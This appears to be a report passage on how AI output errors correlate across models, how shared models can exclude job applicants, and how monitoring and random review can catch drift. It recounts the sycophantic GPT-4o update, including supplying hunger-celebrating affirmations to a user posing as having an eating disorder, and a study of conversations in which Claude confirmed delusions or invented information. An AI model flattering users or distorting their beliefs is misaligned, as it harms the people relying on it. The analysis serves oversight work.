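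Total error grows faster with a shared bias than with independent errors. If every wrong letter overpays, the average error is ten cents a letter, and the total error for N letters is N times ten cents. Doubling the number of letters doubles the loss from a bias but increases the typical net effect of independent errors by only 41%.

Errors can also be correlated without leaning the same way in the long run. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two outputs. The variance of the total is then the sum of the N separate variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

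Variance of the total = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 990,000 letters and a correlation of 0.01, the term in brackets is about 9,901. Its square root is 99.5, so the standard deviation of the total rises about a hundredfold, from $995 to $99,000. The effect is so large because there are far more pairs of letters than letters. Even a correlation of about one in a million would double the variance.

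Even a correlation as small as 0.01 can mean that no errors cancel. Suppose that each month the wrong letters either all overpay or all underpay, with equal chance, and that which letters go wrong is random. The correlation is then exactly 0.01, because errors are rare and most pairs of letters contain none. If the errors instead split 55 to 45 each month, with the larger side varying at random, the correlation is only 0.0001, but the typical net error is still about $9,950, ten times what it would be with independent errors.

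In practice, errors often come in clusters. Suppose the letters depend on 1,000 rules, each of which applies to 990 letters, and the model misreads 1% of the rules in random directions. The model then makes 1,000 independent decisions instead of 990,000, and the office's typical net error is about $31,300.

Correlated errors may still offset one another over time. If their direction changes at random each month, the typical net error after a year is about $343,000, whereas a constant bias of the same monthly size would add up to $1.19 million. Reviewers can't tell the two apart from the first month's totals alone.

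### A slant too small to see in one summary

Rickman's study of care summaries shows how small a bias can be in a single output. The study compared Gemma and Llama 3 with two models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each model summarised the male and female versions of every record at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. The table gives the number of health-related words in each set.

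| Model | Physical health, women | Physical health, men | Mental health, women | Mental health, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| BART | 6,735 | 6,734 | 1,608 | 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 | 5,640 | 1,426 | 1,379 |

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, averaging 3.9 words about physical health for women and 4.1 for men. The difference is one word in every five or six summaries, which no reviewer could notice in a single case. But the total gap is 674 words, and if each word were independent, chance would typically produce a gap of about 170. Llama 3's gap of 78 words is well within what chance would produce.

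The words are not fully independent, because each record had six summaries and health words tend to occur together, so chance could produce a gap larger than 170. Other evidence also supports Rickman's result. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite" much more often for women, frequently to say that a woman managed well despite her impairments. Regressions that allowed for differences between records confirmed these gaps, and about 400 invented case notes gave similar results.

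A difference can also matter in a single case even if it doesn't form a clear pattern. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, which is too few to rule out chance. Rickman points out that even one such remark in a woman's summary could influence a care worker when the summary for an otherwise identical man has none.

These were small models from 2024, and Llama 3 wrote the gender-swapped records, although Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in length. He also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so a model that does well on care records may still be biased on other tasks. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports gender bias in about 94% of the 16 studies that tested for it. Journals may be more willing to publish studies that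 find bias, and the figure doesn't show whether different models are biased in the same direction.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

If different models made different errors, organisations that used different models would make less similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two sets of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. The researchers compared each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

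On the first set, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and on the first set so did models with the same basic architecture or of similar size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

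Random guessing is a low baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers. Many questions include one especially tempting wrong answer, which two people who had learned from different textbooks might both choose. If the answer key is wrong, two good models may also agree on a correct answer that counts as an error, and such questions would make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Researchers would need people's answers to the same questions to judge how much of the agreement is specific to AI.

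Shared errors are a particular problem for organisations that use one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as correct. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked some of those models' correct answers wrong.

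Suppose a second model checks the 9,900 wrong benefit letters and would get half of those cases wrong. If 60% of its wrong answers match the first model's, it will approve 2,970 wrong letters. Both models make these remaining errors, so a third similar model might remove few of them. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against known correct answers.

### Applicants whom every model turns down

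Correlated errors can do serious harm when many organisations assess the same person. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or similar ones. Critics worry mainly about systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker a person applies to turns her down. One rejected application may look too minor for an employer to review, but 20 rejections could keep someone out of work.

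Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 60 CVs, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of missing every interview would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all 20 firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people.

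However, twenty competent firms would not get the exclusion rate down to 0.3%. If a fifth of the applicants clearly lacked the necessary skills, every firm would reject them. If the firms then chose at random among the rest, almost every qualified applicant would get an interview somewhere, but just over 20% of all applicants would still be excluded. The simulated figure could therefore reflect sound agreement about weak applicants, a shared mistake about good ones, or both. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable when applicants are definitely a poor fit.

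*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines how training affects this agreement by comparing the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. A base model has learned mainly to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give better answers.

The researchers set up ten contests in each of 76 occupations. In each contest, a model saw a vacancy and two fictional applicants and chose one to call back. One applicant appeared in eight versions, with names that suggested race and gender and a graduation year that suggested age. Each model judged every version 20 times. The researchers counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant in fewer than half of the trials.

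Systemic exclusion rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. The rate would have been about 1% if the models had made independent, evenly balanced choices, and about 50% if they had always agreed, since each contest has one loser.

Most of the increase in agreement between models had little to do with demographics. Bone and colleagues averaged each model's choices over the eight versions of an applicant, which removes the effect of race, gender and age. The average correlation between models on this measure rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by 0.092.

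Bone and colleagues think the larger increase probably reflects better judgement of skills and qualifications. As evidence, they report that measures of how well an applicant matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3%. Their explanation is plausible, but the measures leave most of the variation unexplained, and the models could share a mistaken idea of what makes a good applicant.

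Demographic bias still affected who was excluded. Exclusion rates across the eight groups ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained ones. The gap between the highest and lowest rates widened from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from almost three to less than two.

Age mattered most. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training. For one family of models, the researchers could compare successive stages of post-training. The stage that most improved the models' judgement of qualifications also increased the age bias.

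Human employers are biased too, but to different degrees. Bone and colleagues cite a large experiment in which US employers called back black applicants less often than white ones, by a margin that varied widely between firms. An applicant who faces bias at one firm may therefore find a fairer one. A modest age penalty that most models share would be harder to escape.

The 17.3% figure is not an estimate of how many job seekers the whole market would reject. All ten models compared each applicant with the same rival, so someone with an unusually strong rival could lose every time and still do well elsewhere. The models had between 14 and 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently. The profiles were also simpler than real CVs, and most of the jobs required a bachelor's degree.

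### Whether shared models shut people out

One obvious remedy would be for employers to avoid sharing models or training data. This assumes that systems built from the same components will fail the same people, which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They divided the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three lenders each refuse 20% of applicants independently, all three will refuse 0.8% of applicants. If all three actually refuse 4%, the ratio is five.

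The researchers trained sets of models on credit and census records, giving the models in each set either the same training data or different data from the same source. Sharing data generally raised the ratio but hardly changed the models' error rates, so testing each model's accuracy separately would not have revealed the problem. On the census data, failures also coincided more for individuals than for racial groups, which means a test for racial bias could miss people whom every model fails.

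Results for shared models were mixed. In one experiment, models built on the same pre-trained image system shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, though the researchers had expected them to share more. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that broader pre-training may have kept the models from learning quirks of the smaller dataset. A list of suppliers and components is therefore only a rough guide to whether systems will make the same mistakes.

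Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a model of two competing firms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* to prove that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse overall. In a simplified case, suppose the firms hire one person each, in random order, from three candidates, only one of whom is good. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, while a shared algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either gets it wrong, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. If the recruiters' errors are independent, the good candidate is hired 88% of the time when the firms use their own recruiters, but 85% of the time when both use the algorithm.

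If both firms rely on their own recruiters, one of them hires the good candidate 88% of the time. If both use the same algorithm, the figure falls to 85%, even though the algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter. This is because a second recruiter judges the candidates independently and may hire the good one if the first firm missed them, while a second firm using the shared algorithm takes the next name on the same list.

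When both firms use the algorithm, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good candidate. A firm that returned to its recruiter alone would cut its own chance to 40.5%, so neither has a reason to do so, even though both would do better, at 44%, if they returned together. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this loss can happen under normal conditions, without the sudden shock people usually have in mind when they compare shared algorithms to a field planted with one crop.

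Raghavan later defended monoculture against several criticisms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), where he and Hedden argue that it doesn't generally leave more people jobless. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether employers share a ranking or use 90 different ones. Under a shared ranking, a candidate who narrowly misses the first job is next in line for the second. Kim and colleagues' exclusion figures come from a different situation, in which the same applicants could take interviews at every firm.

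When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 60 applicants for 30 jobs, a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who found work were more likely to get a job they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone only about twice as likely to be hired, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. A shared model could therefore help people who can't apply to many jobs.

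Hedden and Raghavan argue that whether a single shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to shut out a whole social group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded. If none does, sharing one prevents such exclusion, while a mixture could still exclude a group by chance, since a person can rank second on every list and get no job. Bone and colleagues' models fit neither case, because their age bias was moderate but mostly in the same direction. An employer who switched from one model to another might therefore not help older applicants much.

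A shared error leaves the total number of people refused unchanged only when the number of places is fixed. Jobs, loans and university places come close to this, but many routine decisions do not. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim, it need not approve someone else's, so a shared error can increase total refusals. Even where the total is fixed, the distribution matters. A council with a fixed care budget might provide the same number of hours overall but move some of them from women to men because of slanted AI summaries.

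Hedden and Raghavan also question the comparison with independent human judgement, because people share errors too. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared algorithm could average the scores of many different algorithms. In their simulations, this approach selected better candidates than either separate rankings or an ordinary shared ranking.

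However, those simulations assume independent errors. Averaging 20 scores with independent errors reduces the variance to 5% of a single score's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 52.5%, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

Another objection, which Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps more compelling, is that a shared system may fail to learn from its mistakes. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing her to others, so nobody discovers that she was good. Separate systems would give her several chances. Hedden and Raghavan found in simulations that separate systems were better at identifying the best options, though they note that major platforms already deliberately show some lower-ranked results to learn.

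*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) raises a further objection, that people need several different routes to a good life, not just a fair chance at one. This objection applies regardless of how many people are hired or how accurate the choice is. The paper describes an imaginary society in which everyone takes a single test at 16 to become a warrior, the only well-rewarded role. Even if all children had the same training and the test worked well, those with other talents would have little chance to succeed. In response to related worries, Hedden and Raghavan argue that an algorithm can take account of things people can change, such as their education. That helps applicants who can meet the algorithm's criteria, but it doesn't provide another route for people whose strengths aren't among those criteria.

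### Telling shared judgement from shared mistakes

To find out whether models' outputs agree because they reflect merit, researchers would need a measure of merit that doesn't come from the models. For hiring, they could link each person's applications across employers, record which model each employer used, and track how well people performed once hired.

Nobody can observe how an applicant would have performed in a job she didn't get, so some employers would have to hire a few randomly selected applicants whom their models had rejected. If people whom every model had rejected did as well as those the models had chosen, the models' agreement would be a shared mistake. If they did much worse, the agreement would mostly reflect merit. Researchers would also have to compare older and younger applicants separately, because models could agree for good reasons in general and still be wrong about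 age.

Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments in which employers move towards or away from a shared algorithm. If employers adopted the same hiring tool at different times, for reasons unrelated to their applicants, researchers could see whether more people were rejected everywhere they applied after each change. They could also check whether total hiring fell and whether the same people remained unemployed for longer. The last two checks would test the claim that a shared algorithm changes who gets a job without changing how many people do.

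A benefits office could learn a lot from its reviews if it recorded the direction and cause of each error. Suppose it finds ten wrong payments in a month and all ten are too high. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would go the same way in only one such month out of 512, on average. But if all ten result from one misread rule, they are closer to one finding than ten, and misreading another rule might make payments too low.

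For care summaries, a council would first need a paired test like Rickman's. It could then compare the care that women and men with similar needs received before and after a change of model. If women's hours fell relative to men's after the council adopted a biased model, but not in similar councils that adopted an unbiased one, that would be good evidence that the missing words had affected women's care.

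## Whether slow drift is noticed before it does damage

A council that changes its model on a known date can compare the care women received before and after the change. Drift has no such date, and each step is so small that comparing one week with the next shows very little difference.

Suppose the organisation in the running example grades a sample of its small outputs every week and sets an alarm for any week in which the share of correct outputs falls by at least one percentage point. If the share falls by 0.2 points a week, the alarm never goes off, because each fall is only a fifth of the limit, but after 52 weeks the share is 10.4 points lower. If 1% of the small outputs were wrong at the start, 11.4% are wrong by the end, and the loss has risen from $99,000 a month to about $1.13 million.

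A more sensitive alarm doesn't solve this, because samples vary by chance. With 250 reviews a week and a steady error rate of 1%, measured quality would fall by a point or more from one week to the next about one time in eight. An alarm set at 0.2 points would sound in about two weeks out of five, and managers would soon ignore it. Comparing each week with the starting level works better than comparing it with the week before. If the measurements were exact, a one-point loss would then show up in the fifth week.

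### Reviewers whose standards slip

Comparing December with January only works if a grade means the same thing in both months. Reviewers often judge a letter against the letters they are used to reading, and those get worse too.

Suppose the quality of letters falls by 0.2 points a week, and each week a reviewer's idea of a normal letter moves a tenth of the way towards the letters he has just read. At first his standard falls more slowly than the letters' quality. But once the letters are 2 points below his standard, it also falls by 0.2 points a week, and the gap stops growing. By the end of the year the letters are more than 10 points worse, but to him they look only 2 points below normal. If he reports letters only when they are 3 points below normal, he never reports the decline.

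The rate of one tenth is invented. Written grading rules would probably slow the drift. An organisation can test for drift by mixing some of last January's letters, undated, into this month's pile. If the reviewer now gives them higher marks than he did at the time, his standard has dropped. Software graders can drift too. If a supplier updates the letter-writing and grading models together, both may come to accept the same vague phrasing.

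### Adding up the shortfalls

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for catching small, lasting changes in a production process, now called the cumulative-sum or cusum chart. It keeps a running total of how far the readings fall short of a fixed baseline. After each reading, the new total is

C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

where y is the number of standard deviations by which the reading is worse than the baseline, and k is a small allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when C passes a limit, h. The total never goes below zero, so a long good spell can't build up credit that would hide a later decline. To catch changes in both directions, an organisation keeps a second total for readings that are better than the baseline.

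With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, the total keeps returning to zero while quality is steady, because the average reading adds nothing and the allowance subtracts 0.5. If quality drops by one standard deviation and stays there, the average reading adds 1 and the allowance still subtracts 0.5. The total then rises by 0.5 per reading on average and reaches the limit after about ten readings.

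The usual alternative is to wait for a single reading three standard deviations from the baseline. After the average drops by one standard deviation, a reading that low is still two standard deviations below the new average, which happens only about once in 44 readings. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two rules, and the statistical software firm JMP adds figures for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

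| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Readings until the single-reading rule alarms | Readings until the cusum chart alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cusum chart detects small shifts much faster and gives fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect large shifts, so many users run both rules together. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect, because no other chart with the same rate of false alarms finds a shift of that size sooner.

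In the chapter's worked example, the readings average 50 with a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the average rises to about 56.5. None of the next eight readings exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit of 65, so the single-reading rule is never triggered. The cusum chart signals a change at the twelfth reading, five after the shift, and estimates the new average at 55.2.

These figures apply to a sudden, lasting change. Drift starts with changes too small to exceed the allowance, then grows. If quality in the running example falls by 0.2 points a week and weekly readings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the chart would typically alarm after eight or nine weeks, when quality has fallen by less than 2 points. A single-reading rule measured from the same baseline would take about 11 weeks. The weekly comparison could run all year without a useful warning, so most of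 the chart's improvement over it comes from fixing the baseline. The chart's advantage over the single-reading rule grows when the drift is slower or the readings are noisier.

The readings must also represent the outputs whose quality is in question, which usually means choosing some of them at random. For example, a series of readings from reviewed foreclosure letters can stay level while address notices get worse.

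The baseline must also stay fixed. A team that resets it after every model update hides whatever decline has already built up, and with monthly updates that might be all of it. The baseline also needs to be accurate. If the team sets it half a standard deviation above the true level, the chart will raise a false alarm about every 38 readings.

Even a representative series with a fixed baseline tracks only what someone decided to measure. A chart of factual accuracy would not show that an assistant had become more flattering.

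### The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

People who favour concentrating review on consequential outputs could reply that organisations don't need a chart to detect drift, because users will notice when a service gets worse. The best-documented test of this claim is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (too eager to agree with users and please them).

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two published accounts, describes several checks the company made before releasing the update. Its standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. A small group of users compared the new version with the old one and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update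 because users had responded well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in general use for three or four days.

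In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI thanks the people who had spoken up and says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an outside report, also describes complaints from users. In one exchange, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the number of complaints or weighs them against the company's other evidence.

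The episode supports the claim in one important way, because ordinary use exposed within a weekend what the tests had missed, and the company could withdraw the update at once. An organisation with many attentive users may well learn about a sudden fault from them sooner than from its reviewers.

But this was a sudden change, and users could remember how ChatGPT had answered on Wednesday. If OpenAI had spread the same increase in flattery evenly over 20 updates, nobody would have had such a clear comparison. The complaints are also little evidence about slower changes that may have come earlier. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before, and the version it restored was less flattering than the faulty one, but not necessarily less flattering than the first.

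OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it thinks this weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User approval then helped persuade the company to release the update. OpenAI also reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually and that the problem may have come from combining them. Checking each change separately can miss their combined effect, as it can with slow drift, although these changes arrived together.

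### Two months of complaints about Claude Code

In 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, complained for about two months that its work had become worse. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, concludes from the company's explanation that they were right. The models had not changed, but three faults in the software around them had made the work worse.

One of the three faults began with a change on 26 March that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days later. The company had been investigating user reports since early March but at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Neither its own use of the product nor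 its tests initially reproduced the problems. The three faults affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, uneven decline.

Users noticed the faults, but their complaints took weeks to lead to repairs. The faults were fairly abrupt, and these users were programmers who worked closely with the tool and could see when it failed. Less expert users would probably take longer to notice a slower change.

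Many small outputs have no such user. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who says that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive work, where the user can correct course, but may stay hidden in automated work until three tasks later. This is one person's observation, but it fits the running example. If one model extracts figures from a form and another puts them in a letter, nobody is watching the first model when its output starts to get worse.

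### Bills too small to fight over

A person who notices a small error may reasonably decide that complaining is more trouble than it is worth, and thousands of others may decide the same. A case of automated decisions from before the current AI boom shows how much harm can result.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for rejection. Former employees said the doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening patients' files.

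According to internal records, Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors alone account for about 264,000 rejections, which is consistent with the overall figure. The records came from a spreadsheet of cases handled, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the numbers were denials.

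The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the figures don't give a denial rate. The figures also don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. The company also pointed out that reviews took place after treatment, so a denial affected who paid, not whether the patient received care. But Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse payment for unnecessary care. Patients later sued Cigna in California over the practice. According to The Hospitalist, the company replied that it uses the technology to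 verify coding.

The claims typically came to a few hundred dollars each, and in one document Cigna predicted that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden's experience suggests why. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor, and most patients would be less able to argue their case.

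In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected the change to lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. At that rate, 300,000 denials would save about $40 million. If 5% of patients appealed, 285,000 denials would go unchallenged. These figures are only a rough guide to the scale, because the 5% was a forecast and the $135 comes from a single test.

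Before PxDx, the small size of these claims protected patients, because processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars and Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills than to review them. Once software made refusals almost free, the small size worked against patients, because few would find a challenge worthwhile. An organisation that leaves small outputs unreviewed should therefore consider what happens to an unreviewed case by default, since that can determine who is hurt even when the stakes are the same.

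Cigna's refusals came from a policy it chose rather than from drift, so the case is evidence about complaints only. A 5% appeal rate would be plenty for detection. In the running example, complaints outperform random review once one affected recipient in 500 complains, and 5% is 25 times that rate. An insurer that received 15,000 appeals could easily discover that a rule was often wrong, but only if it wanted to look. One former Cigna executive said it made financial sense to deny everything and see which claims came back on appeal. Even a willing insurer would have to find and repay the patients who never appealed.

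### Harmful conversations that users rate highly

People may not notice some of the harms they suffer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They examined whether a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment.

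To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and people saw only summaries. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model then rated the rest for each kind of risk on a four-step scale from none to severe. A severe risk to someone's grasp of reality means, for example, that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

Severe risks of this kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two severe risks were rarer. Someone who read 1,000 random conversations would have about a 53% chance of finding at least one, and would need to read about 3,900 for a 95% chance. But a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of them. Sharma and colleagues chose that volume as an illustration and expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

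Most of these ratings concern a conversation's potential effects. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. Both figures may be too low, because people who regret a message have no reason to come back and tell Claude.

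The larger model's ratings were within one step of human raters' over 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale it could achieve that and still rate many moderate cases as severe. The screening stage also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe risks. The count of 76,000 is therefore good evidence of little beyond the order of magnitude.

In the study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, including those where they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values. People seem to recognise a message they regret sending much more readily than a false belief they still hold.

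Their approval could also affect later models. In a separate experiment with 360 artificial prompts, the researchers tested the kind of human preference model that developers use in training. Selecting answers that it scored highly barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Ordinary preference training may therefore fail to remove the problem, even if it doesn't make it worse.

The study looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person had ten of them in a row. This matters because Li and colleagues' warning about trajectory neglect concerns harm that depends on a history of use. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' wellbeing, also argues against judging models by single sessions. It cites families who describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and rarely a single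 disastrous reply. These accounts show how the harm can develop but not how common it is. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users could gradually get used to the harms and not notice them until they depend on the assistant, but they didn't measure this.

Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the study uses the company's own data. Anthropic acknowledges that when AI developers publish analyses, they are often answering their own questions. It has since let three outside institutions design and run studies of how Claude is used.

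Sharma and colleagues also came close to measuring drift. They rated more than 500,000 older conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, with the same instructions, so their standard did not change as the outputs did. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because more people were discussing personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects.

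However, these were only the conversations that users had chosen to rate. The rise could mean that Claude's answers had got worse, that people had become more willing to confide in it, or that different people had started leaving ratings. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so nobody can now draw a representative sample from that period to help tell these explanations apart.

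## Whether review can be repaired at a tolerable cost

The cheapest repair to consequence-weighted review is to reserve a fixed number of reviews, called a random floor, for outputs picked at random, whatever their stakes. The organisation keeps its usual rule for most of the review budget. If it grades a random sample every month and keeps the grades, it can later check whether its outputs got worse.

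Suppose the organisation in the running example ranks outputs by stake but reserves 300 of its 2,000 monthly reviews, or 15%, for outputs picked at random. About 297 of those 300 will be $10 outputs, almost the same number as in the earlier calculation, so reviewers again have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of $10 outputs. The organisation gives up about $2,900 a month in corrections to large outputs.

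The chance of seeing a fault falls quickly as the fault gets rarer.

| Share of $10 outputs affected | Monthly loss | Chance of seeing a case in a month | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | $49,500 | 77% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | $9,900 | 26% | 97% |
| 0.01% | $990 | 3% | 30% |

Missing the rarest fault in the table for a year would cost less than $12,000, which the organisation can probably accept unless the stake scores are badly wrong and some of the "$10" errors do serious harm.

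A floor of this size is better at detecting a fault than at measuring it. Each $10 error found adds about $33,000 to the estimated loss, so one month's estimate of a $99,000 monthly loss has a standard deviation of about $57,000. Averaging over a year reduces that to about $16,500. A month in which no errors are found rules out only losses above roughly $100,000 at 95% confidence.

### Small gaps between groups

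Finding a wrong letter takes far fewer reviews than finding a small difference in how a model treats two groups. Suppose reviewers judge whether care summaries describe people's needs adequately, and 50% of men's summaries pass but only 49% of women's do. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of summaries needed from each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

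The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent gap to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, it is about 39,000 for a one-point gap and about 3,000 for a 3.6-point gap.

The random floor provides about 150 small outputs per group each month. At that rate, the organisation would need 22 years to detect the one-point gap and about 20 months to detect the larger one. Even if it used all 2,000 reviews to look for these gaps, detecting the one-point gap would take more than three years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

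Detecting a difference of a given size takes the most letters when the base rate is 50%. If 1% of men's letters and 2% of women's contained an error, about 2,300 letters from each group would be enough to detect the difference. A computer can also count some differences across every output without human review, as Rickman did with health-related words.

Paired tests help when people have to make the judgement. Suppose changing only the gender in a record changes the reviewer's verdict in 3% of pairs, with 2% going against women and 1% against men. The gap is again one point, but detecting it would take about 2,350 pairs, or 4,700 readings instead of 78,000. Each record serves as its own comparison, so differences between people's circumstances no longer obscure the result. But somebody has to suspect a gender bias before running the test.

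### Random audits at the US tax agency

The US Internal Revenue Service has combined targeted and random review for decades. It uses risk scores to select many of its operational audits, which look for unpaid tax. Its National Research Program divides taxpayers into groups and audits a random sample from each. These research audits made up only about 2% of audits for tax year 2014, but examiners check each return in them almost line by line.

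The IRS uses random audits to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train one of the models that select returns for targeted audits. Reviewing a minimum share of AI outputs at random could likewise show an organisation where it has misjudged how much is at stake in an output.

Slides from the Tax Policy Center's *12th Annual IRS/TPC Joint Research Conference on Tax Administration* (2022) show that targeted audits alone would give a misleading estimate of underreported tax. For 2015, targeted audits changed the tax owed by $3,315 on average, while the random sample gave a national average of $1,217. If the IRS had projected the targeted average to all 145 million returns, it would have estimated about $480 billion in underreported tax instead of $176 billion.

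A large number of targeted audits can't easily make up for a small random sample. In one cautious method presented at the conference, each targeted audit represents only itself. Under this method, roughly 800,000 targeted audits contributed about as much to the estimate as 100 to 200 random ones.

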